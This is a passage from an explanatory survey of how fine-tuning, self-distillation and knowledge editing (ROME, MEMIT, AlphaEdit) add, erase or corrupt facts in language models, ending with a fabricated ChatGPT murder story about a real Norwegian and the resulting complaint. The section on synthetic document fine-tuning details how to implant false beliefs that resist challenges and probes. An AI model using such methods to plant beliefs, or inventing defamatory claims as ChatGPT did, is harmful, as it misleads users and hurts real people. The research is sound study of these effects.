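Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The angle brackets measure how closely two lists of numbers align. The last factor is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because Bergadena and Milan have similar keys. After enough steps, Greece can overtake Italy. For a random identifier, the overlap is smaller, so Milan's scores change less. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, and it predicts the order of the four results in the table but not their size.

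The experiment doesn't fully rule out guessing, because random identifiers look so unlike real places that a model could learn to guess about them and still answer normally about Milan. But measurements inside the model favour interference. Its representations of real places drifted by about 11 per cent when it learned name-like places, compared with about 5 per cent when it learned identifiers.

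Fine-tuning on new facts can also reduce accuracy on old facts that are worded similarly. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people and then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the fine-tuning facts of one kind were new and those of the other three kinds were familiar, the model's accuracy on old facts of that one kind fell by more than half.

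This happened after only three passes through the data. DigiDan was trained for four passes, and most of the models of living authors for three, so a short training run does not guarantee that a model avoids this harm. The same number of new facts did much less harm when the data also contained familiar facts of the same kind.

Dang and colleagues then reworded some reasoning tasks to see where the errors would spread. After training on new facts, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 per cent on tasks worded almost the same as the training task, and by 6 or 7 per cent on tasks worded differently. Whether a task had the same meaning as the training task made little difference.

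Researchers disagree about which part of the model causes the errors. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to people's names after learning new facts, and that penalizing changes in the attention parts reduced the errors. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a tiny model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its attention patterns barely changed, and a network without attention layers showed similar forgetting. They concluded that the new facts mainly corrupt the feed-forward layers.

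In that tiny model, recall of the old facts also collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, so stopping early would not have helped. The model had 44 million weights and had been trained only on biographies, which may have made it unusually prone to forgetting.

Some of the forgotten facts are probably still in the weights. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts and then finished with familiar ones, which made up 20 per cent of the data. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and higher than that of a model trained on the same data in random order. Accuracy recovered even for kinds of fact the familiar examples did not cover. Those examples could not have retaught the forgotten facts, so they must have helped the model retrieve them.

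### Self-distillation

Sometimes an editor wants the model to learn new facts, such as the persona's own biography, and freezing weights would prevent that. For such cases, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which trains a model while keeping its outputs close to those of an earlier version of itself.

They first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learned the question format. They saved a copy of this model as the teacher. Then they continued training the model, now the student, on both known and new facts with an extra term in the loss:

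$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{KL}\!\left(P^{\tau}_{\text{teacher},j}\,\|\,P^{\tau}_{\text{student},j}\right)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss. The extra term is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, averaged over the $n$ tokens of the text. The constant $\lambda$, which they set to 1, weights this term. Before computing the divergence, they divide both models' raw scores by a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, which gives more weight to the most likely tokens.

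The effect is easiest to see with $\tau$ set to 1 and the two terms weighted equally at each token. The loss is then lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and those of the training text. Suppose the museum now closes at six, and the teacher gives "six" a probability of 0.10. The training text in effect gives it 1, so the loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.55. "Six" is then the most likely answer, while the other hours keep half the probability the teacher gave them. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing them towards zero.

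With self-distillation, the model learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 per cent under ordinary SFT. Its held-out accuracy ended at 0.908, about 2 points below the peak, compared with 0.780 under ordinary SFT. Self-distillation also prevented about 80 per cent of the forgetting in the two larger models.

Limiting changes to the weights worked less well than limiting changes to the output. LoRA at its best rank, 64, learned the new facts but left held-out accuracy at 0.834. A direct penalty on changing the weights left it at 0.809. In a test with the invented places, applying the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position protected old facts about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

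Kaplan and colleagues also tried the methods on ordinary training data, 15,000 examples from the instruction-following dataset Alpaca. They measured how often a judge model rated the trained model's answers above reference answers, and how many previously known facts the trained model still got right.

| Training | Answers preferred | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 0.820 |
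| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 0.795 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 0.852 |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 0.860 |

The researchers report that accuracy fell by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training, measured from 0.869, the highest accuracy any run reached at any stage. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions, and the other two methods gained accuracy. This check is consistent with the main experiment, but it suggests that forgetting is much milder when new facts are scattered through ordinary instructions than when they make up half the training set.

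### Training on a company's documents

Training on new documents can also displace habits the model learned in post-training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an attempt to turn Qwen3 8B into an assistant that knows the company's internal documents. The researchers measured how well the model recalled the documents and followed instructions.

| Model | Document recall | Instruction following |
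|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

The original model had never seen the documents, so its correct answers were guesses. Training on documents alone more than doubled its recall but cut its instruction-following score by almost half. The researchers then mixed in chat examples with answers written by the original model. This reduced the loss, but no proportion of chat data preserved the original score. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its earlier behaviour.

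Thinking Machines found that even training the larger Qwen3 32B on its own answers made it worse at following instructions. A possible explanation is that each batch is a small sample, so its word frequencies differ slightly from the probabilities the model sampled from, and training on it changes the weights. After the first few steps, the model is therefore training on answers from an earlier version of itself.

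On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write new answers as its weights change. The researchers gave the 70/30 model general chat prompts, and the original model served as the teacher. For each token the student wrote, they computed a penalty:

$$\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the student's answer so far. The average of this penalty over the student's own writing is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Suppose the student starts an answer with a phrase from a company memo, and gives the phrase's first token a probability of 0.60 where the teacher gives it 0.05. The penalty for that token is log 12, or about 2.48. Training makes such tokens less likely.

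This stage restored nearly all of the instruction following. Recall of the documents also rose, from 36 to 41 per cent, although the stage used no documents. The model may have stored more from them than it could express. The result comes from one model and a private set of documents. When *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models trained on new skills, the models regained only part of what they had lost.

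The original Qwen3 writes in a standard assistant's voice, so using it as the teacher for distillation could remove the guide's voice along with the unwanted changes. Thinking Machines did not measure tone. A better teacher might be a model that has already learned the voice from texts with familiar facts, much as the teacher in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment had already learned the question format. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which an instruction-following score doesn't measure.

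Shenfeld and colleagues used a different teacher, a copy of the model with an example answer or a source text in its prompt. The student was trained to match this teacher's probabilities without the extra text in its own prompt. They tested the method on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after Qwen 2.5 7B's training data ended.

The student got every detail right in 89 per cent of its answers to direct questions. SFT on questions and answers reached 80 per cent, and training on the plain articles reached only 9. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the student scored 98 per cent and the SFT model 80. Retrieval did slightly better than the student, with 91 per cent on the direct questions and 100 on the indirect ones, but the researchers always gave it the right article.

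The method took about four times as long as SFT, and with a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse than SFT on science questions. Student models sometimes copied their teacher's wording, beginning answers with "Based on the text..." when only the teacher had been given a text. Ignoring the first few tokens in training mostly suppressed this. The method also did not work as well when the goal was to fundamentally change how a model writes, so it may be a poor way to teach a strong voice.

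### Finding the new facts in a persona corpus

None of these experiments trained a model on a persona's voice and then counted the facts it forgot. Most used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models, and questions with one short answer. A persona's voice appears in long answers on many subjects, and a persona corpus may state a new fact only once. Forgetting in a real persona project could therefore be very different from 15 points.

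Even so, the experiments give editors a good reason to flag lines with facts that are new to the model, separately from checking whether the facts are true. "The tearoom was a stable until 1921, my dears" may be true and still be new to the model, while a popular myth about Van Gogh may be false and already stored in its weights. A reviewer can look up whether either claim is true, but has to test the model to find out whether the claim is new to it.

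Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, automated such tests for long answers. They used 3,468 examples of ordinary instruction data and the base model Qwen3 4B. A second language model split each training answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got an answer that matched the claim and no more than two got one that contradicted it. The second model then rewrote each training answer to remove the unknown claims while keeping the answer's structure and style.

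About 79 per cent of the factual claims passed the test. The researchers fine-tuned one model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for short biographies of 500 people. The share of correct claims rose from 36 per cent with the original data to 56 per cent with the rewritten data. But the total number of correct claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, because the second model declined to write 252 of the biographies, while the first declined 4. The first model had made false claims about almost all of the people the second declined to write about, so the second model's caution was mostly justified. A museum might still want its guide to learn a friendly way of saying it doesn't know.

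Rewriting examples suits a persona corpus better than deleting them, the approach in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025), because a line with an unfamiliar date may also be one of the best examples of the guide's humour. The editor could cut the date, or move it into the training prompt and leave the guide's answer unchanged. Becker and colleagues don't count claims that the prompt already supplies, because the model doesn't need to know them. With the fact in the prompt, the model could learn to put it into the guide's words, and retrieval could supply current facts in the same way after training.

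Nearly every fact about a small museum or a private person will be new to the model. Dang and colleagues' results suggest adding facts of the same kind that the model already knows, and putting some of them at the end of training. The museum could write answers about famous painters in the guide's voice and use them for the last part of the run.

Vyborov, Osypenko and Sotnyk (2024) studied voice and facts together in a small experiment, *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA*. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on interviews with Elon Musk, using a memory-saving form of LoRA, and found that four to five hours of interviews could be enough to teach his style. They then tested the models on 62 facts from three recent interviews. Models trained on those three interviews did no better, within the margin of error, than a model trained only on older ones.

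The evidence is weak because the judge was GPT-3.5, which rated the trained models' style above the original model's in only 54 to 58 per cent of comparisons. Vyborov and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning can teach facts a person repeats often, and recommended retrieval for facts mentioned only once. A model trained on the guide's talks may pick up her habit of citing dates without learning the dates, and give wrong ones in her voice.

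## Changing a single fact in the weights

When the museum moves its closing time from five to six, it wants to correct one fact in the guide's model and leave the rest alone. Researchers have developed two main ways to do this. Knowledge editing changes selected weights directly so that the model states one fact differently. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on many machine-written documents that all treat the new fact as true.

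Experiments often use false facts, because the model can't have learned them already. For example, a researcher might try to change a model's weights so that it places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. If the change were complete, the model would answer "Paris" however someone asked where the tower is. It would also use the fact in reverse, including the Space Needle when asked for landmarks in Paris. Its answers would reflect the consequences, such as that the tower is in France and that visitors pay in euros. Nothing else would change, so the model would still place Pike Place Market in Seattle.

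### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model stores such a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt through the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while software records all its internal activity. In the second, the software adds random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run repeats the noise but restores the recorded activity at one token in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activity matters for recalling the fact.

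They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve information about the Space Needle once the model has processed its name, and that attention later carries this information to the position where the model predicts the answer.

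### Writing a new value

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats $W$, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, as a store of keys and values. Multiplying $W$ by the Space Needle's key $k_*$ gives a value, which is what the layer contributes about the tower. An edit changes $W$ so that the same key gives a new value.

To find the key, the software runs the name through the model after about 50 short random openings and averages the results. It then searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris". A KL penalty on prompts such as "Space Needle is a" keeps the model's idea of what the thing is from drifting. Finally, it changes the matrix:

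$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives. The change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, like the smallest LoRA adapter.

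A toy version with two numbers in each key and value shows what $C$ does. Let the first number of a value stand for Seattle and the second for Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), Pike Place Market has the key (0.6, 0.8), and the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

returns (1, 0), or Seattle, for both. The edit should make it return (0, 1) for the Space Needle. Without $C$, the formula does this, but the matrix then returns (0.4, 0.6) for Pike Place Market, which has moved most of the way to Paris because its key overlaps with the tower's. This is the same kind of interference that Kaplan and colleagues found when they taught models new places.

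Computing $C$ from the two keys gives $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -0.75)$, and the edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.25 \\ 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the update, the layer returns (0, 1) for the Space Needle and still returns (1, 0) for the market. A real layer handles far more than two subjects, so the update can only keep changes to the other subjects' outputs small, not eliminate them.

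Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. All the edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded, and they also held for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer on the same statements also made all of them more probable than the truth, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4 per cent.

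One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine and left another physicist's field unchanged. The model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. So the edit carried over into new sentences, but the model also made up a career to fit.

Successfully editing a fact in one layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* treats successful editing and storage location as closely linked, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between the results of causal tracing and editing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how a rank-one change to the weights can reveal which layer someone edited, and how the edited matrix can reveal the type of fact.

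### Ten thousand edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its results got worse once there were about 32 edits in the same model. The same group's next method, MEMIT, writes many facts together and spreads each one over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The method first works out what the activity at layer 8 should be for each new fact. Starting at layer 3, it then has each layer supply an equal part of the change still needed: a sixth, then a fifth of the remainder, and so on. The update for one layer is

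$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

$K_1$ holds the keys of all the new facts, and $R$ holds the differences between the values the layer should return for those keys and the ones it returns now. $C_0$ represents the old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the update protects existing facts.

After 10,000 edits that inserted correct facts, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7 per cent of the original prompts and 89.7 per cent of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent.

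### France, euros and other consequences

Those tests covered the edited fact, reworded or not, and facts that should have stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) covers facts that should change when the edit is made. If the footballer Lionel Messi joins a team in another country, for example, his league and probably his country of residence change too. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, tests logical implications, questions that combine the edit with another fact, and other names for the same subject. It also tests whether other facts about the subject stay the same.

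Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and follow-up questions the model could answer beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, had average scores between 38 and 66 per cent. The edits nearly always held when the subject was given another name, but the models did much worse on questions about the consequences of the new fact, especially for famous subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on logical implications for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. A famous landmark like the Space Needle appears in many related facts, and the edit changes few of them.

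The researchers also examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights. In about a fifth of them, the model gave the same answer as before the edit. In the rest, the edit had disturbed the related facts without correcting them, and the model avoided answering or wrote something wrong or irrelevant.

With a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, LLaMA scored 29 points higher than with ROME. A model seems to work out a fact's consequences more easily when the fact is in the prompt than when it has been edited into the weights.

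### A fact that works in one direction

A model that learns "A is B" often can't produce the reverse, "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited facts have the same problem. In one example, a model is edited to say that Paris is the capital of England, then asked what the capital of England is. With AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same family, LLaMA-3 8B recalled 98.45 per cent of edits in the original direction and 0.88 per cent in reverse. When the new fact was instead given in the prompt, along with examples of how to use it, the reverse score was 51.78 per cent.

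The failure is unsurprising. As *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, these methods rely on the model reading the subject first and predicting the answer to its right. The edit stores "Paris" under the key for the Space Needle, but a question about landmarks in Paris begins with a different key. The 2022 papers on ROME and MEMIT both warned that each direction needs its own edit.

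Fine-tuning has the same problem when the texts give a fact in only one order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced the problem to that order and ruled out a failure to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed it. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that models which pass reversal tests store a single fact they can use in both directions, and the models still seemed to store each direction separately.

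The separation may depend on how a model learned its facts. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a dataset of related facts. Some developed an internal structure in which editing one fact also changed its reverse and its logical consequences. In models without this structure, edits did not carry over to the related facts. The result suggests that better editing formulas alone may not be enough to make edits consistent, although the models were trained for the experiment and were not commercial chatbots.

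### Realistic questions

Many of the high scores for editing came from tests that gave the model part of the answer, which a real user can't do. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this method, called teacher forcing, in which the software appends the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all of the answer's tokens in one pass. Suppose an edit should teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. Even if the model gets "Horacio" wrong, the test supplies that name before checking "Coppola".

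In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models with ordinary question answering instead. They put instructions before the question, let the model write freely until it stopped, and had another model judge the whole answer. Average success fell from about 96 to 38.5 per cent.

The older tests cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one, which greatly raised the measured success rate. For ROME on Llama 3 8B, without the added instructions, success was 95.4 per cent when the answer was cut off and 47.8 per cent when it was not. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued, repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over or adding something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then wrote that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

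Success rates also vary widely between methods, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the success rates for Llama 3 8B on questions it had answered wrongly before editing. GRACE and WISE keep their edits in an added memory instead of changing the original weights.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
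| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

A single edit with ROME or MEMIT still works about two times in three, far more often than the headline average suggests. The greater problem is making edits one after another, as a museum would when its hours, prices and exhibitions change. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that successive edits slowly erode earlier edits and other facts, then ruin the model. MEMIT withstood more edits than ROME. Writing all the changes in one batch helps MEMIT, but no method Yang and colleagues tried in batches reached a 30 per cent success rate after 1,000 edits.

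Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing on a more realistic scale. They collected more than 500,000 questions from five months of changes to the Wikidata database in 2024. Some versions of the questions imitate a detective, a pirate or a philosopher, to check that an edit still works when the wording is unusual. Editing methods performed poorly at this scale. Retrieval could do better, even by the standards that editing researchers had set, and so could continued fine-tuning combined with averaging the weights of several models.

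### Forty thousand documents about one claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated documents that present a false claim as true, without trying to locate the fact in the weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that the Space Needle is in Paris, the description might explain how the tower came to be built there and what stands on its site in Seattle. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It proposed ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them.

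The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents using LoRA and the ordinary text-prediction loss. Training on these documents alone made the model bring up the claim in answers to barely related questions. To reduce this, they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a marker, which was excluded from the loss. The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model.

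### Measuring how deeply a model believes something

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use an implanted claim or merely repeat it. They based their idea of belief partly on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance*, and they mostly tested behaviour. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and compared fine-tuning on synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

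One group of tests checked whether the model used a claim without being reminded of it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Models trained on synthetic documents or prompted with the claim usually passed these tests, but models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly.

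Another group tested whether the model would keep the belief when challenged. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Letting Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, reason for longer made almost no difference. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

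The last group used probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and applied them to the implanted claims. With both prompting and synthetic documents, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods but not the most plausible ones.

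| Kind of claim | Example | Held up when challenged? | Did the strict probe catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly | No |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
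| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The gravity model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Training tended to succeed more when the model already found the false answer likely, and this explained about 60 per cent of the variation on most measures. The claim that the Space Needle is in Paris would probably belong in the bottom row, because it contradicts a lot of pre-training text. The claim that a small museum closes at six would be much easier to implant, because hardly anything in pre-training contradicts it.

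The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. AlphaEdit changes simple links, such as the one between a tower and its city, so the researchers had to break each long description into single sentences. Some of these were awkward, such as one about the margin of a vote on abortion in Kansas. Adding more versions of each sentence didn't help. The probe results also need some caution, because a probe may detect an implanted claim from unusual words in the documents, such as expressions of surprise, and not because the model represents the claim as unlikely to be true.

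### Consistency, variety and realism

Slocum and colleagues also examined which features of the documents mattered. They started with poor documents that contradicted the description in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and had placeholders instead of names. Then they had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly both strengthened the belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none.

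The likely explanation is that the training loss doesn't depend on who supposedly wrote a text. Training on a document that gives 350°F counteracts training on one that gives 450°F, while a vague document hardly affects either number. A missing name doesn't weaken the link between cakes and 450°F, though it may look silly to a person.

The researchers also changed how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. When every document paraphrased the same description, the model's answers to direct questions still reflected the claim, but it used the claim much less in related tasks. The belief generally appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and obvious falsehoods needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones.

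Conversations could replace documents for implanting facts, but only if the training loss included the user's turns as well as the assistant's. Persona projects usually mask the user's turns, so they may implant facts less deeply than the same amount of plain text would.

### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any false fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts, with around 200 to 500 documents for each, and put the matching fact before every document in training. For comparison, they trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

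The researchers tested the shared model on facts it had never trained on and could only read in the prompt, so the smaller number doesn't mean that 200 documents are enough to store a fact. The model had learned to treat a fact in the prompt as its own knowledge. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9 per cent in the original Qwen3 8B to 65 per cent after training with 100 facts and 86 per cent with 10,000.

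The shared model came close to the models trained on a single fact on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after its original training data ended. It backed down more easily when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. Further training that rewarded the model for not naming the prompt as its source raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this trained it directly on their measure of belief.

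The shared model's one clear advantage was that it kept most of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. The models trained on one false fact lost this ability, though ordinary knowledge tests showed no damage. Implanting one fact had therefore disturbed a much broader ability, and a check on a few unrelated facts could easily miss this.

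A museum's model that presents retrieved text as its own knowledge could give today's hours naturally in the guide's voice. It would sound just as confident if someone had entered the wrong hours, and visitors would not learn that the answer came from a database.

### Why a voice needs fewer texts

About 100 examples were enough to teach a model a chatty tone or a person's email style, but it took thousands of documents to get a model to use a single false claim reliably. Consistency matters in both cases, but the guide's affectionate manner can appear in every training answer, while the closing time appears only in texts about opening hours. The model may also need separate examples for each way of asking about the closing time, including reversed questions and questions about its consequences.

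The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because most of the implanted claims contradicted something the models had already learned, while the voices consisted largely of familiar habits. Kaplan and colleagues also trained models that learned thousands of new facts from short questions and answers, but they tested only whether the models could answer the same kind of question, not whether they could use the facts elsewhere.

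A corpus of a few hundred answers can therefore teach a model the guide's voice well without reliably teaching it her facts. If three of the answers mention closing at five, the model may repeat this when a visitor asks "When do you close?" but still tell a teacher that her class can start a tour at half past five. To store the new time properly, the museum would need many texts that use it in different ways, such as letters to schools, the tearoom's timetable, staff rotas and a list of local museums open after five, and none of them could still give the old time. If the hours changed again in the autumn, the museum would have to repeat this work, whereas with retrieval it would only need to update one line.

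## Checking, correcting and erasing a false claim about a person

A false claim about a person can do far more harm than a wrong museum closing time, which wastes a visitor's trip. It can also be harder to check, because anyone can compare the closing time with the notice on the door, but often only the person described knows the claim is false.

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held a public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT had made this up, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. In March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. By then ChatGPT had stopped giving that answer, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether anything about Holmen remained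 in the weights.

### True details in an invented story

The answer was right that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb found the age gap between the two boys in the story eerily close to the real one. Lomas (2025), in *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations*, reported that noyb could not determine why ChatGPT had produced such a specific story.

The model may have learned Holmen's home town and family details from a web page, guessed them, or picked them up from his earlier questions. A guess is plausible because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and many fathers have three sons. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and ChatGPT had answered with various false stories. noyb accepted that these searches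 could have influenced the answer about his children.

The crime itself probably didn't come from any text about Holmen. People mostly ask "Who is...?" about someone well known, so a model that always answers has to give a reason for the fame. Once it has written that a man "gained attention due to a tragic event", the crime reports about other people in its training data make it likely to describe a crime next. Gekhman and colleagues had trained a model to say "I don't know" when it lacked a fact, which would have been the right answer here.

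If this explanation is correct, the model put together the false statement about Holmen from general patterns in its weights, so there was never a stored statement that someone could find and fix.

### From Oslo to Dublin

noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

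Holmen had already complained to OpenAI himself and, according to noyb, received a template answer. OpenAI told the BBC that it was still reviewing the complaint, which concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since made ChatGPT more accurate. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirmed that ChatGPT now looks people up on the internet and had stopped repeating the murder story. DLN News (2025) reported that a couple of later searches for Holmen's name still brought up false statements, though not the murder story.

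noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to decide the case. It argued that OpenAI's American company controls the model and that the Dublin office mostly handles sales. Under European rules, however, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads on cross-border cases, as the glossary of the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains. Norway is outside the European Union but applies the same rules as a member of the European Economic Area.

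By 30 June 2025 the Irish commission had become the lead authority. noyb's case log has no later entry and lists Holmen's complaint as still pending 20 months after filing.

An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, was handled similarly. It said that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. The Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and the Irish commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, listed it as still pending after 19 months.

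### Asking three hundred questions

If a newspaper had printed the story about Holmen, he could have found the article, read its date and asked the editor for a correction. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national authorities, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models usually contain no records that someone could isolate. They contain parameters, or weights, that represent probabilistic relationships. No weight has a source or a date, and the same weights contribute to answers about many other subjects.

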